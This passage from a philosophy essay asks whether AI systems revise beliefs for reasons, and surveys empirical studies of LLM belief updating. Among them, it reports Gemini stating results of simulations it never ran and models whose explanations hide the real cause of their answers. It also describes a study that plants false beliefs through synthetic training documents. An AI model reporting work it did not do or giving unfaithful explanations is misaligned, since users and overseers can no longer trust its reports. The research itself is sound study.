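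Boghossian's argument from responsibility faces a similar problem. We don't hold toddlers or dogs responsible for their actions either, but they seem to act for reasons, good and bad. Our blaming the engineer and not the detector for a bad forecast shows that the detector can't reflect on its reasons, but it may still have reasons.

### Achilles's notebook

Even if a thinker has to take her premises to support her conclusion, this can't simply mean that she accepts another premise. In a short dialogue published in the journal *Mind* in 1895, Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, has the Tortoise accept two claims about a triangle:

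- (A) Things that are equal to the same are equal to each other.
- (B) The two sides of this triangle are things that are equal to the same.

The Tortoise accepts premises (A) and (B) but doesn't yet accept their conclusion (Z), that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks him to grant (C): if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants this, and Achilles writes it in his notebook. But the Tortoise now has three premises and still hasn't drawn the conclusion, so Achilles needs (D): if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Then he needs (E), and so on. *What the Tortoise said to Achilles* ends months later, with the notebook nearly full and the Tortoise expecting several million more steps.

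Adding a norm as a premise doesn't help. Suppose the engineer connects the sensor to a language model and puts a rule in its instructions, "If the sensor has fired, one ought to believe that it is raining." The model then receives the report "The sensor has fired." To conclude from these that it is raining, the model has to apply the rule to the report. If it can't, the engineer could add "One ought to apply the rules in one's instructions", but the model would have to apply that rule too. At some point the model's weights have to take it from one state to another without relying on another sentence. A norm in the instructions can change which conclusion the model draws, but it can't replace the model's ability to draw one.

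The same problem threatens the taking condition. If taking is a belief that the premises support the conclusion, that belief needs justification, and if the justification takes another inference, we need infinitely many inferences. Boghossian avoids this by treating taking as an intuition, which can justify without needing justification. But the thinker still has to get from the premises and this intuition to the conclusion, and that step looks like an inference. Boghossian answers that a general state can guide behaviour directly. A tennis player who intends to play a backhand if the ball comes to his left doesn't have to reason his way to the stroke. Smithies thinks the player does reason, though unconsciously, because his belief that the ball is coming to his left combines with his conditional intention to produce the intention to play a backhand now.

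If Boghossian is right about the tennis player, some states with conditional contents can guide a thinker without further inference. But then why couldn't the evidence guide her directly, without a state that represents its support? Crispin Wright (2012), in his comments on Boghossian, concludes that we should drop the taking condition, partly by comparing inference with rational action. Carroll's regress proves that a taking state can't turn a system that makes no inferences into one that does. It doesn't prove that we should drop the condition, because a taking state might still accompany every inference.

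### Inference or association?

Cameron Buckner, Millière's co-author, argues that rational inference is possible without language or explicit thought about support. In his account of the lowest bounds of rational inference, an animal can grasp a rational connection by judging that its present situation resembles a certain kind of situation. His examples include elephants that treat Maasai men as dangerous, but not Kamba men or the women and children of either group. He also describes lions that have learned that giraffes may get stuck in a sandy river bed, and so can classify a giraffe they see there as catchable, although lions generally leave giraffes alone.

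Buckner gives two conditions for calling such a judgement rational. The judgement has to depend on how the animal itself represents the situation, so that it makes sense as the animal's own reason. The features the animal matches also have to fit how its environment works, as sand does slow giraffes down, so that the judgement is justified. So the animal has to represent the sand and the giraffe, but it doesn't have to represent the connection between them as a reason.

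The obvious reply is that this is mere association. Boghossian makes this reply to Hilary Kornblith, who counts transitions between representations as reasoning if they depend on content. Boghossian's example is a depressive who thinks that he is having fun and then that the world is full of suffering, a transition that also depends on content. Smithies finds the example less convincing, because in real life the man probably already believes that the world is full of suffering, and having fun just brings it to mind. He also argues that the taking condition wouldn't exclude association. The depressive could take his having fun to support the claim that the world is full of suffering, and this could cause him, by association, to believe that he is the King of Spain. Taking could produce the belief about suffering in the same way.

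Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's *Inferential Transitions* offers a way to tell inference from association. Someone who learns that bananas are really red, and that she has been the victim of an elaborate prank, will stop inferring that something is yellow from its being a banana. Such reasons don't break an association between two ideas. To do that, she has to experience each idea repeatedly without the other. Inferences, on their view, also follow logical rules, though not necessarily consciously. In one experiment they cite, people read a sentence of the form "if *p* then *q*" and then saw *p* for 50 milliseconds, too briefly to notice it. This made *q* easier for them to process. Seeing *q* instead didn't make *p* easier to process, whereas an association would probably have worked in both directions. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think such transitions are enough for an implicit kind of taking.

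By these tests, our detector doesn't infer. No information about the sensor can change how the detector responds to a firing. To change that response, the engineer has to retrain it on hours when firings and rain don't coincide, much as one would weaken an association. The detector's rule also applies only to firings and rain. For the same reason, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum deny that a built-in routine from "it is raining" to "the streets are wet" is inference. A system that applied Bayes's theorem to any hypothesis and any reading would come closer to inferring, because its rule wouldn't depend on the subject matter.

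Buckner's animals are harder to classify. Matching by similarity is not a logical rule, so it wouldn't count as inference in Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's sense, but an animal that relies on it might still pass the test of responding to reasons. The piping plover, one of Kornblith's examples, fakes a broken wing to lure predators from its nest, but stops doing so for a particular animal once it has found that animal harmless. Extinction of an association could explain the change if the plover needs many harmless visits, but that explanation would be much weaker if the plover stopped at once after seeing the animal ignore a nest full of eggs.

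There may be no single point where inference begins. *Rethinking Inference* rejects the assumptions that inference needs language and explicit rules, and places cases along three dimensions. For learned systems too, asking what each capacity makes possible may be more useful than looking for one threshold.

### From error to the concept of a reason

| What the system has | What this makes possible |
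|---|---|
| Contents that can be false | Being wrong about the world, and so having something to correct |
| Separate states for evidence and hypothesis | Keeping the evidence while changing its mind about the hypothesis |
| Sensitivity to strength of support | Weighing conflicting evidence |
| A representation of the source's reliability | Discounting evidence without evidence against the hypothesis |
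| A representation of the support relation | Examining or correcting the link between evidence and hypothesis |
| The concept of a reason | Asking whether it ought to hold a belief, and accepting criticism |

If the functional theories of content are right, the detector's flag may have content that can be false. But the detector has no separate states for evidence and hypothesis. Its number is 0.659 when, and only when, the sensor fires, so the same state records the firing and forecasts rain. If the engineer looks out of the window, sees that it is dry, and sets the number to 0, the detector loses its only record of the firing. A device with a separate record could set its forecast to 0, keep the record that the sensor fired, and check for another cause, such as dew.

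A system can respond to how strongly evidence supports a belief without representing that strength. Suppose the engineer adds a poor second sensor that fires in 30% of rainy hours and 20% of dry ones. Given the weather, its firings are independent of the original sensor's. If only the good sensor fires, the probability of rain is 0.628. If only the poor one fires, the probability is 0.074. A device that counted firings would treat both cases the same. A trained network could get both right because its weights give the good sensor more influence, even if none of its internal states represents that one sensor is better than the other.

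### A sensor that may be stuck

Now suppose that before the reading arrives, the engineer learns that there is an 80% chance that the sensor is stuck on, so that it fires whatever the weather. Otherwise it works as it did in the log. The weather has no effect on whether it is stuck. The probability of a firing is then

- in rain: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.98
- in dry weather: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84.

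When the sensor fires, the probability of rain becomes

P(rain | fires) = (0.3 × 0.98) / (0.3 × 0.98 + 0.7 × 0.84) = 0.294 / 0.882 = 1/3.

The original detector would still give rain a probability of 0.659. But the firing is now very weak evidence of rain, and the probability has barely moved from 0.30. The possibility that the sensor is stuck doesn't count against rain, since rain is as probable with a stuck sensor as with a working one. It is an undercutting defeater, like the news about the neighbour's hose. The firing also raises the probability that the sensor is stuck from 0.80 to 0.907. If the sensor stays silent instead, it can't be stuck, and the probability of rain falls to 0.05, as it did before anyone suspected a fault.

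The engineer might hear about the fault only after the sensor has fired. A system that has kept a record of the firing can then lower its probability of rain from 0.659 to 1/3, although it has no new information about the weather. This looks much more like changing one's mind for a reason than the earlier change from 0.30 to 0.659 did, because the system's response now depends on whether the firing is a good guide to rain as well as on the firing itself.

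Could a simple table do the same? The engineer could give the detector a warning light and store the number 1/3 for "light on, sensor firing". The detector would then give the right answer in this case without representing anything about the sensor's condition. The difference shows up in new cases. If *s* is the probability that the sensor is stuck, the forecast after a firing should be

(0.27 + 0.03*s*) / (0.41 + 0.59*s*),

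which gives 0.659 when *s* is 0, 0.404 when it is one half, and 0.30 when it is 1. A system with a state for the sensor's condition can use this state for any value of *s*. It can also use the state for other purposes, such as deciding whether the same sensor is good evidence of dew, or whether to dry the contacts and see if the firing stops. The table would need new entries for all of this.

Researchers could look for such a state inside a network, but finding it wouldn't show that the network uses it. Millière and Buckner report an experiment in which researchers erased information about grammatical number from a language model's internal activity, and the model got worse at matching verbs to subjects. Researchers could do the same here by erasing the information that the sensor may be stuck. If the network used that information, the forecast should go back up towards 0.659.

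### What still needs a normative concept?

The system that moves from 0.659 to 1/3 has to represent that the sensor is stuck, which is a non-normative fact. It doesn't have to represent that it *ought* to lower its forecast, because its updating procedure lowers the forecast. Carroll's regress shows that some procedure would have to do this even if the system did represent that it ought to.

A system could go further and represent the support relation, with a state that means, for example, that firings are 4.5 times as probable in rain as in dry weather. It could then work out what a firing *would* show before one occurs, or detect that it had the ratio wrong. This might satisfy Ye's condition, and perhaps Boghossian's too, but it needn't involve a normative concept. In *Sense of Natural Meaning in Conscious Inference*, Nes notes that philosophers disagree about what the thought connecting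 premises to a conclusion represents. Some say it represents that the premises are good reasons for the conclusion, while others say it represents that they support or imply it. Nes compares the connection to *natural meaning*, the sense in which spots mean measles. If it is enough to represent that the firing means rain in this sense, a system can satisfy the taking condition by representing an evidential fact.

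However, "support" may mean either that the firing makes rain more probable or that it justifies expecting rain. A defender of the taking condition could insist on the second meaning because of the link to responsibility, but that would make it even harder to explain how a toddler could infer anything.

A system does seem to need the concept of a reason to understand some criticisms of its beliefs. Suppose the engineer and a colleague agree that the probability of rain is 1/3 and that the sensor is probably stuck. The colleague then says that the engineer shouldn't have relied on a sensor she had never tested. This criticizes her earlier belief, and no further probability about rain or sensors would express it. A system without normative concepts could learn from the episode that tested sensors predict better, and start testing them. But it couldn't understand that it had believed something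 without good reason.

Smithies thinks it is irrational to draw a conclusion while denying that one's premises support it. A system that never represents whether its premises support its conclusions can't be irrational in this way, because it has no evaluation of its own reasoning to go against. Its forecasts can still be terrible.

If revising a belief for a reason means discounting evidence when its link to the hypothesis turns out to be weak, a system can do it by representing sensors, weather and probabilities. If it means what Tyler Burge calls *critical reasoning*, in which a thinker evaluates her reasons as reasons, the system also needs a normative concept. Whether the resulting belief is justified and whether the system really has beliefs are separate questions.

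### Is a training update the system's own revision?

The stuck-sensor system's revision is an in-use update. It is less clear whether a training update could be a system's own. Hofweber and colleagues describe fine-tuning a language model and directly editing its beliefs as external modifications. In their view, neither is a rational process for the model, because both are done to it. They think norms of coherence can still apply to the result. If an edit leaves a model confident both that it is raining and that it isn't, something is wrong with the model, regardless of how it acquired those beliefs.

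This seems right for the detector. When the engineer logged another 90 hours in which the sensor fired, only 30 of them rainy, retraining lowered the detector's number to 0.60. The detector never represented those hours and did not decide whether to learn from them, and the engineer could have got the same result by typing in 0.60.

But training and editing are external in different ways. Typing in 0.60 produces that number whatever the weather has been, whereas training produces it because of what the log contains. Training also depends on the detector's existing forecast, *p*. If it adjusts the log-odds of *p* in small steps, each rainy hour with a firing sensor pushes them up in proportion to 1 − *p*, and each such dry hour pushes them down in proportion to *p*. At 0.659 the pushes from the original log cancel out, since 270 × 0.341 and 140 × 0.659 are both about 92. The 30 new rainy hours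 add an upward push of about 10 and the 60 new dry ones a downward push of about 40, so the forecast falls. The evidence explains this change, which it wouldn't if the engineer had made up the number.

Does that make the log the detector's reason? Forgotten evidence in humans is only a partial parallel. Most people can't remember how they learned that tigers are native to Asia, but they still seem justified in believing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the view that their belief still rests on whatever originally caused it. If that view is right, a system could base a belief on evidence it hasn't kept. But these people once had the evidence, for instance when they read about tigers in a book, while the rows of the log were only ever inputs to the algorithm that set the detector's numbers.

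What counts as "external" also depends on where we draw the system's boundary. Imagine a robot that keeps its own log and retrains itself every night. Its weights change because of something the robot does, but digestion also happens inside an animal and isn't a rational process. It matters more whether what the robot represents about its evidence controls the training. Suppose its sensor was stuck for 100 hours, 30 of them rainy. If the robot simply adds these hours to the original log, its forecast after a firing falls to 300/510, or 0.588. This is too low for a working sensor, because the robot has treated faulty readings as evidence about how good readings relate to rain. If it recognises that the sensor was stuck and leaves those hours out, the forecast stays at 0.659. There is a decent case for calling this second update the robot's own, because it depends on what the robot represents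 about the source of its data.

### Evidence that arrives in use

Hofweber and colleagues also argue that rules for revising beliefs on new evidence, such as Bayesian updating, didn't yet apply to language models in 2024, because it was unclear what would count as evidence for one. They say that people get evidence by observing the world or learning from others, and that language models by themselves can't perceive. Training on images doesn't change this, because a model trained on comic books, for example, isn't connected to what the pictures depict. They allow that developers could in principle give a model something like perception by feeding it images from a camera.

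Their own definition of a model's *credence*, or strength of belief, makes room for in-use updates. They ask the model whether *p* is the case, and compare the probability that it will assent, as(*p*), with the probability that it will dissent, ds(*p*):

cr(*p*) = as(*p*) / (as(*p*) + ds(*p*)).

Answers that neither assent nor dissent, such as refusals, don't count. Suppose a model gives assent to "Is it raining?" a probability of 0.24 and dissent 0.56. Its credence in rain is 0.24/(0.24 + 0.56) = 0.30. The engineer then puts the sensor's report in front of the question, and the probabilities change to 0.56 and 0.29. The credence is now about 0.659, although the weights haven't changed. For a system that works through a conversation, the earlier text helps determine its present state, much as a person's recent experience helps determine hers. This is a reply to an objection Hofweber and colleagues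 could raise, that the prompt has changed but what the model believes has not.

A harder problem is that one model can take part in many conversations at once. If one user reports that the sensor has fired and another reports that it hasn't, the same weights give rain a high credence in one conversation and a low one in the other. It would be odd to call this a single thinker with contradictory beliefs. We could instead say that each conversation has its own believer, or that only credences that stay the same across all conversations belong to the model. In the second case, most updates made during use wouldn't revise the model's beliefs. A robot with one body and one continuous record of its surroundings mostly avoids this problem.

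The claim that models lacked evidence was doubtful even for text-only systems. If learning from others through communication can provide evidence, then a message saying that the sensor has fired seems to provide it too, even though the message, like human testimony, may be false. The claim is weaker still for systems that work with cameras and tools. A robot's camera image depends on what is in the corridor now, and the report a model gets from a weather service depends on the weather now. Both can make a hypothesis more probable, which is all that evidence requires in the sense used here. These systems can also look for evidence, as when a robot turns its camera towards the chair or a model checks a second weather service because the first seems unreliable.

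Hofweber and colleagues could still ask whether this is evidence *for the system* or only for the people who use it. A weather report in a model's context is a bit like Koplik spots to a doctor who doesn't know what they mean. The model has to represent the report's content and connect it with rain. Images may pose a further obstacle. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum tie inference to representations with parts like those of a sentence, and *Non-Inferential Transitions* discusses whether picture-like states can figure in inferences. If they can't, the robot's step from its camera image to "there is a chair" isn't an inference. The robot could still base its belief on the image, since many philosophers think that people base perceptual beliefs on experience without inferring them.

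Connecting a model to a camera or a weather service is therefore not enough to show that it revises its beliefs for reasons. An image of a chair might simply trigger a robot to turn back, even after someone has told it that a poster of a chair hangs in the corridor. If the robot took the poster into account and drove on, the image would be more than a trigger.

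## Do present systems revise beliefs on the evidence they are given?

An engineer can test whether a robot takes a poster into account by hanging one in the corridor and seeing whether the robot drives on. Language models are harder to test because researchers must first decide what counts as a model's belief and how to measure its strength.

### Measuring what a model believes

Hofweber and colleagues suggest that researchers can approximate their formula for credence, which compares assent with dissent, by looking only at the words "yes" and "no". They leave out answers like "I am quite sure that it's raining", which combine a claim about rain with a comment on the speaker's confidence, so that researchers can check whether such comments match the credence. The formula captures only what a model reveals in its answers, so it would give the wrong result for a model that had learned to lie.

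A simpler method is to ask the model how confident it is. Kim and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and also measured the probability each model gave to its answer and the spread of its answers over repeated samples. These measures can disagree. When they supplied a text that reached the right answer by a guess or a vague memory, the models' stated confidence didn't change significantly, but the other two measures rose slightly. A third approach is to train a probe on the model's internal activity, as researchers did with the Othello model.

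Stated confidence also has to follow the rules of probability before we can compare it with Bayes's theorem. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested this in 30 scenarios about future events by checking whether someone could sell a model bets that would lose it money whatever happened. For example, if a model gives two exclusive outcomes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, someone could sell it a bet on each for a total of 1.10, when at most one of them pays out 1. When asked about related events in separate conversations, the three models usually broke the rules of probability more than half the time. In a single conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4.

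This bears on the earlier puzzle about a model that takes part in many conversations at once. A single conversation is a better candidate for a believer with coherent credences than the model as a whole. But a model that can see its previous answers can use simple arithmetic to make the next one fit them, so coherence within a conversation doesn't show that the model had a settled view before anyone asked.

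Even a perfect measure of credence, taken only once, would not show how much evidence the credence rests on. Suppose one coin has landed heads in 2 of 4 tosses and another in 20 of 40. Someone who began by treating every possible bias as equally likely should give heads a probability of 0.5 for both coins. If each coin then lands heads in 12 of 16 new tosses, she should raise that probability to 15/22, or 0.68, for the first coin but only to 33/58, or 0.57, for the second, because she already had more evidence about the second. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) describes a test of this kind for language models, in which the model reads a coin's record, receives 8, 16 or 32 further outcomes, and predicts the next toss.

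### Do models move in the right direction?

Kim and colleagues asked their models questions with no supporting text, with a true explanation, with an explanation whose sentences they had replaced with conflicting ones, and with an explanation for a different question. The table shows stated confidence, then the share of correct answers.

| Text supplied | GPT-4o, science questions | GPT-3.5, arithmetic problems |
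|---|---|---|
| None | 0.925 / 0.730 | 0.740 / 0.078 |
| True explanation | 0.986 / 0.915 | 0.998 / 0.951 |
| Conflicting explanation | 0.875 / 0.675 | 0.931 / 0.023 |
| Irrelevant explanation | 0.861 / 0.700 | 0.765 / 0.066 |

True explanations raised the confidence of both GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. Conflicting explanations lowered GPT-4o's confidence, but GPT-3.5 became much more confident about arithmetic while getting almost everything wrong. Kim and colleagues conclude that only GPT-4o responded to conflicting evidence as a Bayesian would, and only when measured by stated confidence.

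The arithmetic result doesn't establish that GPT-3.5 updates in the wrong direction, because it measures the model's confidence in whatever answer it gives. If a faulty calculation leads the model from one wrong answer to another, higher confidence in the new answer may be a reasonable response to a calculation it has no grounds to distrust. To show that a model updates in the wrong direction, researchers need to track its credence in a fixed hypothesis. The drop in confidence after irrelevant text on science questions is a clearer failure, since such text should leave confidence unchanged. A student who received an irrelevant passage in an exam might start to wonder whether she had misunderstood the question, though.

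In 2024, Peter Hase, Hofweber and colleagues made a stricter comparison, this time for training updates. They built a set of partly artificial facts for which they could calculate what an ideal Bayesian would believe after learning something new, then edited a language model to accept the new fact. The edits carried over poorly to related claims and left the model with inconsistent beliefs. The study tested only editing methods on one small model, and models that update during use have since done much better.

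In one of Filbry and colleagues' tasks, a model chooses among six experiments to identify which of eight types an invented protein belongs to. The prompt gives the starting probabilities and how likely each type is to produce each result, so the correct answer can be calculated. The researchers compared the models with a program that did this calculation exactly and chose its own experiments. Models that had to answer at once gave the true type a probability that was, in the end, at least 30 percentage points lower than the program's. Models that could write out their reasoning first came close to the exact answer, and one of them, Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters, matched the program throughout.

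A harder version had no exact solution and required simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified this without prompting, but without a way to run code, it sometimes reported results from simulations it had never run. With access to Python, it wrote a suitable program and again came close to the right answer.

The protein task resembles giving a model the engineer's table and asking it for 0.659. A model can pass by doing arithmetic on probabilities someone else supplied, without judging for itself what supports what. The other task, a game of twenty questions about animals, comes closer to testing that judgement, because the model itself estimates how well each animal fits each answer. The researchers then checked whether its overall probabilities followed from those estimates. With reasoning, Gemma 4 was mostly consistent for up to ten questions. The check tests only consistency, so a model could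 pass even if its estimates were wrong, for example if it was sure that whales lay eggs.

Other recent results are more mixed. *BayesBench* (Jiang and Efroni, 2026) gave seven models of between 3 and 70 billion parameters a series of clues to a hidden quantity over several turns. Larger models were better at inferring the quantity and occasionally matched the Bayesian answer, but they weren't reliably better at predicting what would happen next. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) tested models as jurors. The larger models' beliefs correlated moderately with the Bayesian ones, but all the models deviated from Bayesian updating, even when the prompt told them to follow it.

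### Training a model to follow its evidence

Developers can also train a model to update its beliefs better. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) studies models that recommend flights. In each of five rounds, the model chooses one of three flights for a user and then learns which one the user preferred. From the user's preferred flights, it must infer how much the user cares about departure time, duration, stops and price.

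The researchers compared two versions of the same model, taken from earlier work by Linlu Qiu and colleagues. One had learned from the user's true choices, the other from the recommendations of a program that applied Bayes's theorem to the choices so far. The program's recommendations are sometimes wrong, but they fit the evidence so far, which the user's true choices may not. For example, suppose a user wants to leave early, but her first choice suggests that she likes cheap flights. The evidence then favours the cheapest flight in the next round. If she picks another, training on her choice rewards an answer that nothing in the conversation supports, while training on the program's recommendation rewards the cheapest flight.

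On new conversations, the model with Bayesian training agreed with the Bayesian program 84% of the time, and the model trained on true choices agreed 69% of the time. The untrained model did little better than chance, which was 33%. This comparison favours the first model, which was trained to imitate that program. The models' mistakes are more informative. When the Bayesian-trained model was wrong, it gave an average probability of 52% to the program's second choice and 17% to its last. For the other model, the figures were 48% and 26%. The Bayesian-trained model's uncertainty also matched the program's more closely, with a correlation of 0.61 against 0.30. Neither model's accuracy changed significantly when the researchers shuffled the evidence, whose order shouldn't matter to a Bayesian.

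Wu warns that successes like this do not show that training is itself a Bayesian update of a network's weights. In the flight experiment, training changed how the model responds to evidence when it is used. The weight changes need not have followed Bayes's theorem, just as a teacher can drill a student in probability by methods that have nothing to do with it.

### Does it matter where the evidence comes from?

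In the stuck-sensor example, a good reasoner gave less weight to a firing once it learned that the sensor might be faulty. Kim and colleagues looked for something similar by giving models the same answer with stronger or weaker backing, for instance from a reputable source or an anonymous online post. Both models stated higher confidence when the backing was stronger. In another test, guesses and vague memories raised the models' accuracy almost as much as good explanations did. The researchers take this as a failure to notice unreliable evidence. But a vague memory that the answer is "oxygen" is still some evidence for oxygen, and a model with no better idea would be right to use it. It should do so with less confidence, and GPT-4o's stated confidence on the science questions did fall slightly, from 0.925 to 0.902.

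*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) separates a model's own view from the evidence it receives. In an arithmetic test, nine models first gave probabilities to various answers and then received a suggested answer, either from a user or from a tool. The results fit a simple equation for the odds between any two answers:

log odds afterwards = *w* × log odds before + effect of the suggestion.

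The second term is zero if neither answer is the suggested one. For a Bayesian, *w* is 1. In the nine models it was between 0.20 and 0.65, so they gave up much of their original view. Suppose a model favours 56 over 54 by 9 to 1, and a tool then reports 58. If the tool was equally likely to report 58 whether the true answer was 56 or 54, the odds should stay at 9 to 1, but with *w* at 0.5 they fall to 3 to 1.

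This could be a response to an undercutting defeater, although it looks like a mistake. If a calculator disagrees with someone's sum, she has reason to doubt her working as well as her answer, so she should also be less sure that 56 is a better candidate than 54. The models kept more of their original view when a number came from a user than when the same number came from a tool. That fits this interpretation, because tools are usually better at arithmetic. The interpretation would be more convincing if *w* also changed when a particular tool turned out to be faulty. Otherwise the models may have learned only that text labelled as a tool's output tends to be right, much as our detector could store a separate number for each position of a warning light.

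With images, learned expectations can override the evidence. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), An Vo and colleagues showed models altered pictures of familiar things, such as the three-striped Adidas logo with a fourth stripe, and asked them to count. The models were right only about 17% of the time, and instructions to rely on the image alone or to check the answer helped very little. These were 2025 models, and newer ones may do better. It's also unclear why they failed. A model might have registered the fourth stripe but given more weight to its expectation, or its image processing might have lost the stripe before any weighing took place. Only the first would be a failure to revise a belief on evidence the model had.

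The source of an argument can also affect how strong a system judges it to be, though arguably it shouldn't. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) reports a preregistered study with 2,976 ratings from five chat systems and one automated evaluator. Each system rated the strength of short political arguments, and only the organisation credited with each argument varied. GPT-6 Sol gave an argument about national security an average of 0.359 when it was credited to the anti-war group CODEPINK and 0.639 when it was credited to the College Republicans. For an argument about civil rights, the averages were 0.742 and 0.721. The effect of the source therefore depended on the argument, which a simple preference for one organisation wouldn't explain.

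Loi's explanation is that the models rate an argument partly by how plausible it is that its source would have made it. In an earlier exploratory test, Claude Sonnet 4 lowered its rating of an argument for Germany's debt limit when it came from a Social Democrat, and wrote that the position didn't fit her party. In another run, it raised its rating of an argument for *reforming* the limit when it came from a fiscal conservative, on the grounds that he must have had strong reasons to change his mind. The second inference would be sensible for deciding whether to believe him, but not for rating the argument. Its premises and logic are the same whoever wrote it, and anyone who can read it can judge them directly.

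The study doesn't establish this explanation. It had no condition without a source, so it can't show whether CODEPINK's name lowered the rating or the College Republicans' name raised it, and Loi didn't vary plausibility separately from credibility or expertise. The effects were small in every comparison for two of the systems, GPT-4o and the evaluator. In the exploratory test, Sonnet 4 ended one conversation by writing that an argument's strength should depend on its reasoning rather than on who makes it, and ended another by writing that it is important to consider the source. Either norm can be right in some cases, but the model gave no rule for choosing between them. A model can therefore state how evidence ought to be weighed without any sign that a stable norm governs how it weighs evidence itself.

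### Beliefs from documents the model distrusts

The evidence discussed so far reaches models while they are in use. *Believe It or Not* (2025) examines evidence given in training. Researchers generate many documents that treat a false claim as true and train a model on them. They then test how deeply the model believes the claim by asking questions several steps removed from it, challenging the model to reconsider, and using probes to check whether the model represents the claim like other things it takes to be true. By these tests, the method often works well, and much better than direct editing or stating the claim in a prompt. It works less well for claims that contradict basic knowledge of the world, and the model's representations of those claims remain distinguishable from those of its other beliefs.

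Before this training, a Llama model was asked to rate how artificial the documents looked. On most subjects it rated them as highly artificial, often nearly as artificial as documents that began with an explicit warning. Training on them still changed the model's beliefs. After training, the models rated the documents on the subject they had been trained on as more realistic than the original model had.

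This case is almost the reverse of the robot that left faulty readings out of its log. When asked, Llama could identify a reason to distrust the documents, but its training didn't depend on the answer. If a training update is a system's own revision only when the system's view of the evidence controls it, this update wasn't Llama's own. Llama could still use the resulting belief as a reason for other beliefs, and the tests with distant questions suggest that it often did.

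Computer-generated text may be accurate, so a document's artificial look isn't a decisive reason to reject it. A better test would tell the model which documents are false and see whether it learns less from them. A model that learned just as much from them would have a problem that better updating during use could not fix.

### Is the stated reason the real one?

A model's explanation of its answer may have little to do with what produced that answer. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A for new questions, even when it was wrong, and their explanations hardly ever mentioned the pattern. Gemini's imaginary simulations can't have caused anything, but the invented figures may well have determined its answer once the model had written them down. The model would then have had an operative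 reason that was false, as Othello did.

Tsvilodub and colleagues tested whether their flight models' recommendations depended on the models' beliefs about the user by changing those beliefs inside the models. From 500 examples, they calculated the typical internal activity associated with a given preference, such as a liking for short flights. They then blended this activity into the model at 33 positions in the text and across eight layers. If the model relied on its belief about the user, its recommendation should have changed whenever the new belief favoured a different flight, and stayed the same otherwise.

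The Bayesian-trained model behaved as predicted 77% of the time, with equal weight given to cases that called for a change and cases that didn't. The model trained on true choices did so 52% of the time, which is close to chance. Adding random activity of the same size had hardly any effect, so the results weren't just due to disturbing the network. Probes could still read the belief in the model's upper layers, but changing it there did nothing, so a probe alone would have wrongly suggested that those layers used it.

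The researchers took the preferences that their probes had read from the model trained on true choices and put them into the exact formula for choosing a flight. The formula agreed with the Bayesian program 78% of the time, 9 percentage points more often than the model itself did. For the Bayesian-trained model, the same procedure gained only 2 points. The model trained on true choices seems to have had information about the user that it didn't fully use.

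These results are among the best evidence that a language model can base an output on a belief, in at least the causal and dispositional senses. The model's belief about the user changes with the user's choices, and its recommendation changes with that belief. But 77% is well short of perfect, and the intervention had to be very broad, because changing one position in one layer had no effect. The typical activity may also have contained more than the preference it was meant to represent. The main experiments used one 9-billion-parameter model on one task, though two other models showed a similar pattern.

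A further experiment tested whether the model revises its belief round by round or works it out afresh from the whole conversation. The researchers blocked some of the connections through which the model draws on earlier text. Agreement with the Bayesian program fell from 84% to 56% when the model could only update round by round, and to 68% when it could only gather all the evidence at once. So the model probably relies more on going back over the whole conversation. A Bayesian gets the same answer either way, but a system that works out its view from scratch each time isn't quite revising an earlier belief, even if its answers look as though it were.

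Another way to connect stated beliefs with actions is to train a model to write down its beliefs before it acts. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) describes a method in which Llama 3.1 learns from a Bayesian teacher to write out the probabilities of the possible answers before choosing a question or a guess. The model then produces its action from text that includes the written belief, so the belief can guide the action, but it may not. Researchers could check by changing the written probabilities and seeing whether the model asks a different question.

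### When actions and explanations come apart

Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, argues that language models' outputs systematically lack basing. He gave Claude Opus 4.5 two kinds of technical problem and checked the main results with GPT-5.2. In each round, the model received some measurements, proposed a cause for the current performance, chose one change, and was shown the result.

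The first problem was to make ten small programs run faster by choosing among 12 compiler settings. The model received only indirect measurements of the processor's activity, such as how often the processor failed to find data in its fast memory, or cache. The second was to improve the training of a small image-recognition network by choosing among 24 changes, such as changing the learning rate. Here the model received direct measurements of the error and other relevant quantities. Chacón Sartori counted an action as successful if performance improved, and an explanation as successful if the measurements changed as it predicted.

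| | Successful actions | Successful explanations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler settings | 72% | 41% | +31 points |
| Network training | 60% | 90% | −30 points |

With one of the programs, the model proposed a change to reduce cache misses. The program ran at most 1.3% faster, but the cache miss rate stayed at about 22.2%, so the improvement must have had another cause. In the network task, the model correctly identified that a change of training method had made training unstable. It responded by limiting the size of each adjustment, but the error rose from 0.77 to 1.17.

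Chacón Sartori concludes that the "because of" relation is missing in both tasks. In the first, the model acts successfully without a correct explanation, and in the second, it gives a correct explanation but does not act successfully. He proposes that understanding requires coherent reasoning, explanations that fit the facts, and actions that follow from those explanations.

But neither result shows that the model didn't act on its explanation. If the model chose its compiler setting because it expected fewer cache misses, it based its choice on that expectation, even though the program ran faster for some other reason. The model would have been lucky, and perhaps would have misunderstood the program. Similarly, a doctor may prescribe an antibiotic because of a correct diagnosis, even if the bacteria turn out to be resistant. Limiting the size of adjustments is a natural response to unstable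 training, so the model's choice in the second example seems to have followed from its diagnosis.

The scoring method can't show whether a model based its action on its diagnosis, because it compares explanations with measurements of the program or network, not with what caused the model to act. Chacón Sartori accepts that the measure is only a proxy for having found the true cause, and estimates that its values could be off by 10 to 15 points. A researcher would have to change the model's diagnosis while keeping the measurements the same, and see whether the model chose a different action. If it chose the same action regardless of the diagnosis, the case that it doesn't base its actions on its diagnoses would be much stronger.

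If both rates cover the same rounds, the action and the explanation must both have succeeded in at least 13% of compiler rounds and 50% of network rounds. The averages don't show whether the model acted on its explanation in those rounds.

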